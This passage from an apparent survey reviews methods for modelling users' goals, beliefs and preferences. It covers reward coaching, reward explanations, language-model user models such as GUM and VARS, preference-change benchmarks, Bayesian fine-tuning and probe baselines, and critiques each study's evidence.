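*One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) describes a system that estimates, for each part of the reward function, the probability that the person knows about it, and updates that estimate as they act. Suppose there is a fire in a building's central hallway, and the system starts with even odds that a visitor knows about it. A visitor who knows would enter the hallway with probability 0.05, and one who doesn't with probability 0.9. If the visitor heads into the hallway, the probability that they don't know rises to 0.95.

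The successor to reward coaching, SPEAR, also chooses how to describe what is missing. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the person's reward function from their actions.
2. Simulate what they would do next, and mark the places where this would go badly under the true reward function.
3. Choose phrases that cover all these places, such as "the central hallway".
4. Tell the person that these places have a bad reward.

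For the third step, SPEAR minimises

Σ cⱼxⱼ + L Σ oⱼxⱼ, while making sure that the chosen phrases cover every marked place.

Here xⱼ is 1 if the message uses phrase j and 0 otherwise, cⱼ is the penalty for using the phrase, and oⱼ is the number of places on the safe route that the phrase also covers. L is a large number, so the second term discourages warnings that would steer the person away from the safe route. If L is 100, "the central hallway," which has a penalty of 3 and covers none of the safe route, totals 3. "The north half of the building" has a penalty of 2 but covers five squares of the safe route, so it totals 502. If every possible message covers part of the route, SPEAR looks for another route that is easier to describe.

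The message does not have to be accurate. If only two squares of the hallway are burning, "the central hallway is on fire" still sends the visitor the right way. This is sensible in an emergency, but the same message could mislead a firefighter who relied on it. Model reconciliation would not allow it, because each update must match the system's own model.

Tabrez and colleagues tested SPEAR on simulated evacuations, where its messages substantially increased the reward that the simulated people earned. It could choose from nearly 10,000 phrases within 50 seconds, while an earlier method took one to two minutes to choose from ten. In a demonstration with two real robots, one stopped the other from throwing away an energy drink. None of these tests involved people, so they do not show whether someone in a burning building would understand or follow the message.

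### When the reward is not the problem

SPEAR assumes that people understand its phrases, that they plan rationally, and that their mistakes come from having the wrong reward function. The last assumption is the most restrictive, because it requires people to have correct beliefs about what their actions do.

In the evacuation, the assumption does little harm because SPEAR represents a fire as a negative reward, so not knowing about the fire is the same as having the wrong reward function. It would do more harm with the Lunar Lander players who crashed because they misjudged the physics. A coach that attributed the crashes to their reward function would conclude that they did not mind crashing and tell them that crashing is bad, which would teach them nothing useful.

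The demonstration methods make a similar assumption. Lee and colleagues assume that the user knows everything about the task except the reward weights, and Choudhury and colleagues assume that the user knows the transition function. Suppose a user wrongly thinks that the delivery robot can get stuck in mud. They could think it takes a detour to avoid getting stuck, and learn nothing about how much its reward function penalizes mud. Showing the user more detours would not correct the mistake.

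### Showing or telling

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, sort ways of explaining a reward function into two groups of three:

| Group | Method | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Full reward function | Every feature and its weight |
| Features | Subset | Only some features, such as the most important |
| Features | Abstraction | Broader concepts that combine several features |
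| Behaviour | Trajectories | Examples such as the best and worst paths |
| Behaviour | Policy summary | The system's actions in a few informative states |
| Behaviour | Factored policy | How much each action contributes to each part of the reward |

They expect descriptions of features to work better in simple tasks and examples of behaviour in complex ones. They propose an experiment to test this but report no results. The two can also be combined. Lee and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people understand a robot's policy better if demonstrations accompany the numbers.

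Sanneman and Shah also propose four tests of whether someone understands a reward function: describing it freely, choosing its features from a list, picking the best of several trajectories, and producing the best trajectory. Several tests are useful because someone may know that the penalty for crossing mud equals that for taking three steps and still fail to work out the robot's route.

The fourth test scores the user's trajectory as 1 − (R_best − R_user) / R_best, where R_best is the reward for the best trajectory and R_user is the reward for the user's. This works when rewards are positive. But if every step has a negative reward, the best trajectory might earn −5 and a poor one −10. The poor trajectory would then score 2, higher than the best one's score of 1.

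### People who copy instead of inferring goals

A user might not think about rewards. Someone who has seen the delivery robot avoid mud may expect it to do the same wherever the surroundings look similar. This is closer to imitation learning, which predicts actions from similar past situations without inferring a goal.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested what happens when a system assumes the wrong kind of learner. They created two methods for choosing examples. One picks trajectories that narrow down the reward function for a learner who uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The other is designed for a learner who imitates, and repeatedly adds the example that leaves that learner with the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

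They then gave both sets of examples to both kinds of simulated learner in a grid world, in a version of Pac-Man and in a simulation of HIV treatment. Learners usually predicted the system's behaviour much better from examples chosen for their own kind, but in two cases examples chosen for the other kind did about as well on at least one measure. The IRL learner did better in the grid world, where it could represent the reward function perfectly, while the imitator predicted more actions correctly in the other two settings.

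Lage and colleagues also ran a study with 147 people, using the grid world and the HIV simulation. Participants saw one set of examples and predicted the system's actions in new states. The researchers concluded that people use different approaches in different contexts, and that matching the examples to a person's approach can improve their predictions. A system therefore cannot use one model of the learner for every task. Showing a range of strategies, as in the driving study, may be a reasonable compromise when the system does not know how the user is learning.

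### How people read explanations

People may use the same explanation in different ways. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied this with AI classifiers that used five features to judge things such as the quality of a wine. An importance explanation showed how strongly each feature affected the AI's answer. An attribution explanation also showed which answer each feature favoured.

The researchers asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting the AI's answers, and found four strategies:

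- Focus on a few features that seem to matter in general, and ignore the explanation.
- Look at the features that the explanation marks as important, and recall cases where they had similar values.
- Add up the influences for and against each answer.
- Look for patterns in the importance scores alone, without considering the features' values.

The last strategy is a mistake, because the same importance score can favour either answer. CoAX, a cognitive model, simulates all four strategies and random guessing. It stores past cases, gradually forgets them, and retrieves the ones most similar to the current case.

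Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from 335 people online and found the version of CoAX that best fitted each person's answers. Apart from those who seemed to be guessing, everyone shown an attribution explanation appeared to add up the influences. With importance explanations, only 37–39% did so, and 22–35% seemed to ignore the explanation. This suggests that showing the direction of each influence as well as its size would improve the explanations.

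The table compares CoAX with the best of three standard machine learning models. Lower numbers are better, and BIC is a measure of error that penalises models with more adjustable parameters:

| Explanation | Prediction error: CoAX | Prediction error: best alternative | BIC: CoAX | BIC: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
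| Attribution | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

An error of 0.31 means that CoAX gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 0.73 on average. CoAX had the lowest error in every condition, but a small neural network had a better BIC for attribution explanations. At the group level, the accuracy of simulated participants correlated at 0.988 with that of real ones. The researchers had fitted the simulated participants to the same people's answers, which makes the high correlation less impressive.

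In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), the same researchers extended the approach to people who can choose between strategies. Their model, CoXAM, gives each strategy a value:

value = probability of success − γ × expected time

A higher γ means the person cares more about speed. Suppose one strategy is right 73% of the time and takes 11 seconds, while another is right 72% of the time and takes 9. If γ is 0.01 per second, their values are 0.62 and 0.63, so the person would use the faster one. A neural network learns from practice which strategies to choose.

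The researchers identified strategies with 24 students, then tested 340 people on wines and mushrooms. Some people saw a weight for each feature, which they had to multiply by the feature's value before adding up the results. Others saw a decision tree or a mixture. Participants had to predict the AI's answer, then change one feature to make the AI give a different answer.

Neither kind of explanation was always better. For mushrooms, people predicted 78.7% of the AI's answers correctly with the decision tree in front of them, compared with 65.6% with the weights. For wines, people who had to rely on memory got 72.3% right after learning the weights and 63.9% after learning the tree. People also succeeded more often at changing the AI's answer about a wine with the weights (43.6%) than with the tree (26.8%).

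CoXAM reproduced the differences in prediction accuracy well (a correlation of 0.91) and those for changing the AI's answer less well (0.72). Here too, the researchers had fitted the model to the same participants. They had also excluded 300 other people who failed a comprehension test, so the model describes people who understood the explanations' format. A designer could use such a model to decide which explanations to test on real people, but it may not represent the most confused users.

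### Choosing the next explanation from the user's answers

A system can also test the user after each explanation and use the result to choose the next one. *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) did this with an AI that distinguished two similar Japanese characters. Participants saw five explanations, one at a time. After each one, they rated it and predicted the AI's answers for 12 images, which covered three correct and three incorrect answers for each character.

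The system then explained the type of case that the participant had predicted worst. Some participants saw typical examples, some saw maps of the parts of each image that affected the AI's answer, and some saw whichever they had rated higher. Control groups saw the same kinds of explanation in random order.

In all, 488 people took part in at least part of the study. Choosing explanations this way led to higher average scores than choosing them at random for typical examples and for the combination, but not for the maps alone. Scores varied a lot between people, and Yeung and colleagues report no significance tests, so the benefit is uncertain. The approach doesn't depend on a theory of how people learn, but frequent tests could quickly become annoying outside an experiment.

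When the user and the system work together, the user's actions can replace a test. The robot in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) makes apple juice with a person in a video game. It plans who should do what, then compares the person's movements with those it expects for each possible sub-task. If the probability that the person is following its plan falls too low, the robot explains what each of them should be doing and shows what the next action will change. It assumes each explanation makes the person more likely to follow the plan.

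Gao and colleagues compared this with a robot that never explained anything and one that explained whenever the person had done nothing for 9.3 seconds. They had 27 valid participants, seven to ten per group. Teams finished their first order faster when the robot tracked the person's plan than when it gave no explanations (p = 0.044). But the overall test for differences between the three groups was not significant (p = 0.152), and there was no clear difference on the second order, when everyone had some practice. Participants found the robot that tracked their plan significantly more helpful than either of the others.

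When someone departs from the robot's plan, they may have a different goal, be using the wrong action, or not know what an action does. The robot does not try to work out which, so its explanation covers all three. Even if the person has found a better plan, the robot treats the departure as a misunderstanding and explains its own plan. It changes its plan only if the person carries on after the explanation.

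## Building a user model from conversation and computer use

Most of the methods so far need a designer to list the possible goals, beliefs or messages in advance. A language model can work without such a list. For example, *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that monitored the screen of one of its developers. It inferred from a friend's wedding invitation that the developer might need a suit, and found a place to rent one within their budget.

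The user model in such a system is a collection of sentences, and the evidence can be any text or image that the language model can process. (A language model may also represent things about the user in its activations without writing them down.)

This flexibility requires giving up an explicit link from wants and beliefs to behaviour. In Bayesian IRL, one formula gives the probability of each choice under each reward function, so it determines both how far to update after a choice and what to expect next. Shaikh and colleagues' system inferred from one person's emails about food deliveries that they valued convenience and would pay for it. That inference does not specify how likely the person is to order dinner tonight, or how much a month without orders should lower the system's confidence, so the language model has to make a new guess each time. Its assumptions about people can be as wrong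 as a designer's, and they are harder to check because nobody has written them down.

One remedy is to put the link back. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, give the example of a user who says they have been taking a new medication for two weeks. The user may be anxious about side effects, pleased with their progress, or thinking of stopping. Luo and colleagues' system, PUMA, keeps a probability for each hidden state and learns two models:

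- a transition model, P(new state | old state, system's action), which predicts how a reply will affect the user;
- an observation model, P(message | state), which predicts what a user in each state would say.

Suppose the system starts with even odds that the user is anxious or confident, and asks about side effects. If an anxious user would give a worried answer with probability 0.8 and a confident user would do so with probability 0.1, a worried answer raises the probability that the user is anxious to 0.89. PUMA chooses actions that should reduce its uncertainty and lead to responses that have been set as preferred. In tests on healthcare dialogues, it tracked users' states better than language-model baselines and led to better long-term outcomes. But those tests relied on datasets in which users' states were labelled, and few everyday conversations have such labels.

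### Propositions from computer use

Shaikh and colleagues call their design a general user model, or GUM. It has four main steps:

1. Observe: a vision-language model turns screenshots into a written record of what was on the screen and what the user did. The system can also take in notifications, emails or other files.
2. Propose: a language model explains what the record suggests about the user and writes propositions. It gives each one a confidence from 1 to 10 and a score for how quickly it will go out of date.
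3. Retrieve: a search finds earlier propositions with similar wording, favouring recent and varied ones. A language model then labels each as identical, similar or unrelated to the new one.
4. Revise: the language model rewrites related propositions in the light of each other and gives them new confidences.

In one example, the system had recorded with confidence 6 that a user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then saw the user send such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and recorded that with confidence 6 too. It revised the proposition to say that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with confidence 10. Bayes' rule would usually give a smaller increase. If two independent pieces of evidence would each raise the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.6, together they would raise it to only 0.69.

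The published description of how the system handles time is also inconsistent. When the system searches its propositions, it multiplies each one's relevance by exp(−2 × decay score × age in days). Shaikh and colleagues score a lasting fact (someone is a PhD student) at 1.0 and a passing one (they are fixing a memory leak) at 0.6. But a higher score means faster decay in this formula, so after one day the lasting fact would keep 14% of its relevance and the passing one 30%. The software may use the scores the other way round.

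An assistant called Gumbo uses the propositions to decide when to offer help. Let P be the probability that a suggestion is useful, B its benefit, C₁ the cost of a useless interruption and C₂ the cost of withholding useful help. Gumbo makes the suggestion if

P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

With B = 6, C₁ = 3 and C₂ = 1, Gumbo interrupts when P is above 0.3. The calculation is explicit, but the language model estimates all four numbers. Gumbo still showed too many suggestions, so the developers limited it to one a minute.

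To test the propositions, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people each feed 200 of their own emails into the system. Each person then judged 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions:

| Version | Judged accurate | Brier score (lower is better) | Win rate in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.15% | 0.17 | 0.618 |
| No retrieval | 73.28% | 0.36 | 0.463 |
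| No retrieval or revision | 74.41% | – | 0.420 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but people preferred the full system's propositions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A score of 0.17 is much better than 0.36, but only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that a system would get by giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76. The confidences were still informative at the top of the scale, where participants judged every proposition with confidence 10 accurate. Most of the calibration error was underconfidence, which is safer for an assistant than overconfidence.

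A proposition can also pass an accuracy test fairly easily. For example, participants accepted "aware of the risks associated with investing", which would be true of many people. The study did not measure how often participants would accept propositions written about someone else.

Without a model of how the evidence arises, the system treated a phishing email as a sign of the recipient's interests, with fairly high confidence. Recipients don't choose the emails they get, so receiving an email should count for much less than writing one.

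Five people who knew the researchers directly or through acquaintances then used Gumbo for five days. On the first day it only observed them. Accuracy and calibration were similar to those in the email study, and two participants asked to keep the assistant afterwards. This is encouraging for such an intrusive system, but the group was too small and too closely connected to the researchers to show how most people would react.

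### Preferences from users' reactions

A GUM learns mostly by watching. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, present a system called VARS that also learns from how users react to its answers. It stores preferences as rules, such as "when solving algebra, show each step", and learns which ones to bring up. For each message, VARS does the following:

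1. A small language model extracts any new preferences from the recent conversation. It finds 97.5% of them, but only 37.7% of what it extracts is correct, so later steps have to filter out the rest.
2. The system stores each preference with a vector, a list of 256 numbers that represents its content. Preferences that seem to apply everywhere go straight into the prompt.
3. It searches for other preferences that fit the current request and scores them.
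4. It adds the highest-scoring ones to the prompt, and the main language model answers.
5. It estimates from the user's next message whether the answer was good, and updates two vectors that represent the user.

The score in the third step is

score = relevance to the request + (β_L z_L + β_S z_S) · v

Here v is the preference's vector, z_L is the user's long-term vector and z_S is the user's short-term vector. The weights β_L and β_S set how much each user vector counts. The long-term vector carries over between sessions. The short-term vector starts each session at zero, and older reactions gradually lose influence on it.

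After the user replies, both vectors change in proportion to

g × (r − b) × (v_used − v_expected)

The reward r runs from −1 to 1, and b is a running average of this user's rewards. The last term is the difference between the average vector of the preferences VARS used and the average expected from the scores. A good reaction moves the user's vectors towards the preferences VARS used, and a bad one moves them away.

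The reward comes from a list of keywords. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1, while "thanks" or "continue" can count for up to +1. The number g is a guess about whether retrieval was responsible. Suppose the user replies "incorrect, redo it" and b is 0. If VARS had found a clearly relevant preference, g is 0.2 and the update has a weight of −0.2, because the main model probably made the mistake. If it had found nothing similar to the request, the weight is −0.9.

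VARS explicitly links what users want to how they behave, but the link is very crude. For example, it would learn the wrong thing from a polite user who writes "thanks" before giving up.

Hao and colleagues tested VARS on maths and coding tasks with 60 simulated users, who had 43 preferences each on average. Every user took part in 60 sessions of up to ten turns:

| Method | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | Words or word parts typed by the user |
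|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Written summary after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Full history in the prompt | 52.4% | 31.4% | 213.7 |
| Retrieval without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| All preferences in the prompt | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

VARS did not solve significantly more tasks than the written summaries (p = 0.276), but it did reduce timeouts (p = 0.046) and typing (p = 0.021). These were one-sided tests, and the timeout result would not be significant in a two-sided test. Having no memory worked about as well as the summaries for solving tasks, so the user model mainly saved effort here.

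The evidence that the vectors represent what users want is weaker. Users with similar preferences had only slightly more similar long-term vectors (correlation 0.04, p = 0.093), although the most similar quarter of user pairs differed significantly from the least similar quarter in vector similarity. The long-term vectors were also tiny, averaging 0.0033 in length after 60 sessions. Unless the weights are large, vectors this small would barely change the scores, which makes it hard to explain why timeouts were so much lower than with retrieval alone. In a smaller test with a stronger language model, removing both vectors raised timeouts only from 10.7% to 14.0%.

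### Simulating what a user would say

Researchers can also train a language model to respond as a particular person would. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the obvious method, training the model to imitate people's past messages, mostly teaches style. A model might learn that someone uses a lot of emojis and still give the opposite of their opinion.

HumanLM instead rewards a model for getting six aspects of the person's state right: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication. The training works as follows:

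1. A language model summarises up to 20 of the person's earlier responses as a profile.
2. Given the profile and something new, such as a news report about a wildfire, the simulator describes one aspect of the person's likely state. For emotion, it might write "empathy towards victims".
3. A second language model acts as a judge. It compares several such descriptions with what the person really wrote, and scores each from 0 to 1.
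4. The simulator also writes full responses, after reasoning about the person's state, and the judge scores these too.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring descriptions and responses more likely.

Scoring the aspects separately gives the simulator feedback on each one. With a single score for the whole response, a reply with the wrong stance could score the same as one with the wrong emotion.

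Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on Humanual, a benchmark they built from 216,000 responses by 26,000 people, including book reviews, political comments and work emails. A different judge from the one used in training scored how well each simulated response matched the real one. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, so it still missed most of what people said, but it did better than the next best method (10.4) and the untrained model (9.5). Its average improvement over the best alternative on each dataset was 16.3%.

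In a second test, 111 people answered questions about themselves and then wrote a response to a Reddit post. HumanLM and two other models used the answers as a profile to simulate each person's response, and participants compared the simulated responses with their own. HumanLM's response was judged the most similar by 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. Its average similarity rating was 6.5 out of 10. Wu and colleagues report two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of participants who found its response mostly similar or nearly identical to their own.

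The judge only checks whether a state is consistent with what the person wrote. Nobody asked the people in the benchmark what they believed or felt, and a sarcastic comment could come from anger or amusement. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, although a simulator that only has to predict responses may not need to resolve it.

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by inventing the user's hidden states. A language model creates a user with changing goals, beliefs and moods, and writes that user's messages. A teacher model sees these states and adapts its replies to them. A student model then learns to produce the teacher's replies from the conversation alone.

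This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of following users' preferences from 23.4% to 56.8%. The same model with HumanLM's training scored 43.6%, but HumanLM was designed to imitate users, not to help them. GPT-5-mini scored 90.8% without this training. All three models that Wang and colleagues trained got better at personalisation, but one, OLMo, lost 8.2 percentage points on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs.

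The student cannot recover information that the conversation does not contain. Wang and colleagues show that an ideal student would reproduce the teacher's replies in proportion to how likely each hidden state is, given the conversation. If 60% of the simulated users who write a certain message are anxious, the student would give the reply meant for an anxious user 60% of the time. Asking the user may be better than answering this way.

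### When preferences change

An assistant that talks to someone for months also has to notice when its user model is out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has six months of conversations, averaging about 163,000 tokens (words or parts of words). This account follows the November 2026 version.

In one example, a restaurant owner is upset after a breakup and likes it when the assistant tells her stories. Then a fire damages her restaurant, and the community helps to rebuild it. After this and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans, but she does not say so in the conversations about those events. When she later asks for a boost of confidence before a debate, the model must choose among five replies. The right one is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong ones is a story, which she would have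 wanted before.

Li and colleagues ran the full benchmark on 25 models: eight from OpenAI (GPT-4o to GPT-5, and the o-series), nine from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 3.1 Pro) and eight from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku to Opus 4.5). The table gives the best from each company, along with GPT-5 and the average:

| Model | All questions | Unchanged preferences | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
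| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| Average of all 25 | 26.3% | 27.9% | 25.1% |

Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each question to five models without the conversation history and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This removes questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, but it also makes the most natural-looking reply usually wrong, so a model that picks that reply by default will score below chance. When Li and colleagues kept every question that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy was 11.9 percentage points higher. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they greatly understate how often an assistant would be right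 in ordinary use.

All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, but only by 2.7 points on average, so most of the difficulty has little to do with change. On average, 29.2% of the wrong answers were the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. Almost all of this excess came from the conversations written by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% in those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% in those written by Gemini 3 Flash.

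A test of two newer models gives clearer evidence that they fail to infer changes. It used 200 questions, all about changed preferences:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

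Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so the models were not just missing the evidence in a long text. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. Even when the user had stated the new preference, GPT-6 Astra got about half the questions wrong, so it also had trouble choosing a reply that matched that preference.

The intended answers are mostly reasonable. Li and colleagues told three people the old preference, showed them what the user had said about the event, and asked them to pick the new preference from five options. The majority chose the intended one in 52 of 60 cases. The people had an easier task than the models, since they knew which preference might have changed and did not have to match it to a reply.

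Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell by about ten points when it was given only the ten passages from the history that best matched the question's wording. A conversation about a fire has few words in common with a question about confidence, and this kind of search found the conversation about the event less often than random selection would. GUMs and VARS also search by similarity, so they could have the same problem, though Li and colleagues did not test them.

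*CAPTURE* (2026), a method for telling real changes of preference from false memories planted by an attacker, also used HorizonBench. It resolved contradictions better than two other memory systems (0.72, compared with 0.65 and 0.58), but revised beliefs no better than simply favouring recent passages did (0.78, compared with 0.79). It used its own measures, so these figures are not comparable with the 52.8%.

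### How often people's preferences change

To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In each of seven surveys, participants rated 52 everyday preferences from 1 to 7. Each time, they named something new they expected to do before the next survey and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they rated the same six again.

After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. With a threshold of two points, this happened after 45.7% of those events. The simulation uses a probability of 15% for each event.

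These figures do not show that the events caused the changes. Li and colleagues left out events that were delayed or cancelled, which could have shown how much ratings change without the event. Xu and colleagues' companion-robot study showed that people often change their answers when they simply see the same question again. Li and colleagues' participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

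If the figures are roughly right, an assistant should usually keep its old estimate after a life event. Any given preference had only about an 8% chance of changing after such an event, although events that changed any preferences changed an average of 2.6 out of six. By contrast, 59% of HorizonBench's questions are about preferences that have changed, so an assistant trained to do well on these questions might see changes where there are none.

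It may be better for an agent to respond to an event by asking the user. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, found that agents often fail to do this. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but correctly made only 69.4% of the decisions that depended on the user. All the agents did worse on information they could get only by asking than on information they could infer. When the option a user had previously preferred was no longer available, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions and did better on the information they had to ask for.

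### Updating as Bayes' rule requires

Even when preferences stay the same, language models often update on evidence incorrectly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise their beliefs during a conversation. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open-weight models over many turns. Larger models were better at identifying the type of user, but could become too confident in a task about biased coins. When judging a social situation, models sided with the user more after talking to them than after only reading the same evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates in strategic games were close to Bayesian at first but got worse as the interaction went on.

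Training can help language models infer a user's preferences. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) uses a task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 625 possible sets of weights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that, without training, language models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

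A program can solve the task with Bayes' rule. It keeps a probability for every set of weights, updates these probabilities after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to reproduce this program's recommendations, including its mistakes. They trained another copy to recommend the flight the user preferred.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two copies. The copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the right answers. The untrained model was close to the 33% expected by chance. The right answers probably teach less because nobody can know the user's preference in the first round, so the right answer is partly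 luck, while the program's recommendation shows what to conclude from the evidence so far.

The copy trained on the program also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its third, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. The copy trained on the program also had a more accurate internal representation of the user's preferences. Transferring that representation to the other copy improved its recommendations, though not to the same level.

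*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends this kind of training to asking questions. Its teacher chooses each question by expected information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues' robots do, and updates its estimate of the user after each answer. The student learns both the questions and the estimates. One task is to recommend a film after asking the user to compare pairs of other films.

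This training restores some of the information that sentences leave out, because the teacher program has an explicit formula for how preferences lead to choices. It also brings back the risk of misspecification. The simulated travellers normally chose the best flight according to their preference weights, as the program assumed. When Tsvilodub and colleagues made three of a user's choices random, both models trained to copy the program agreed with it significantly less often. The program also assumes that the weights never change, so a model that copies it would not learn when to discard old evidence about a user.

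## Testing whether a user model is right and whether it helps

Saying that a system has a good model of its users can mean that the learning method works, that the model predicts what people do, that the system relies on the model, or that people benefit from it. Each claim needs its own test because a study can support one without supporting the others.

### Recovering a known model

Researchers usually start by simulating users with known wants and beliefs, running the method on their behaviour, and comparing the result with the truth. This is hard to do with real people because nobody has a complete record of what a person wants. Li and colleagues, for example, can tell when an assistant relies on an outdated preference only because they set each simulated user's preferences themselves.

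A method that cannot recover the wants of simulated users who behave exactly as it assumes is unlikely to work with real people. Passing this test is weaker evidence, because the same formula may have both generated the behaviour and interpreted it. A more demanding version adds simulated users who break the assumptions, such as ones who plan only two steps ahead, and gives the method no more data than a real person would provide. It should also compare the inferred wants and beliefs directly with the true ones, since several combinations can produce the same behaviour.

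### Predicting better than a trivial baseline

With real people, researchers can check whether the model predicts what someone will do or say next. They should test it on people and tasks it did not learn from, and compare it with a baseline that uses no information about the individual. For example, Sreedharan and colleagues report a score of 0.935 for their labelling model, but the score is hard to interpret because they don't report one for a baseline that always answers "explicable".

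The right baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that a system has inferred something hidden about a user, the baseline should measure how much of it anyone could tell from the surface of the text. This is the main issue in a recent dispute about language models.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model inside Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight chatbot with 13 billion parameters. As it reads, the model represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, called activations, and updates this list at every layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from these numbers:

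p = σ(θ · x)

Here x holds the activations, θ holds the learned weights, and σ turns their weighted sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training the probe does not change the language model. Since a probe can only add up weighted numbers, researchers often take high accuracy as a sign that the language model has already computed the fact.

Chen and colleagues trained their probes in three steps:

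1. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age group, gender, level of education or economic status.
2. They added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message, and recorded the activations at its final token.
3. They trained a probe for each category on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest.

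They called these reading probes. They also trained control probes, which use the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reanalysed the same conversations without using a language model. Garg's baseline was a classifier that sees only which words, pairs of words and short strings of characters appear in the text:

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common category | Wording alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
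|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Economic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The probes compare well with the first column of figures but do no better than the second. Every reading probe scores within the interval for wording alone, and every control probe scores below the wording classifier.

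Garg proposes reading any probe's score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score from the full input:

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, with a ceiling of 1, the share is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. But the gap between 0.92 and the ceiling is so small that changing the 0.94 by one percentage point would change the share by about 0.13, so Garg relies on the raw accuracies here.

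The wording revealed so much about the user because Chen and colleagues had told the language model to make sure that the conversation reflected the user's gender. To check the conversations, they had GPT-4 guess the user's attributes. Its guesses matched the assigned gender 93% of the time and the assigned economic status 95% of the time. This is reassuring about the labels, but it also means that a reader could infer these attributes from the text.

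Chen and colleagues argue that the probes did more than pick up the raw text, because they were generally more accurate in the model's deeper layers. This is weak evidence, since deeper layers may just combine the same verbal cues from across the conversation.

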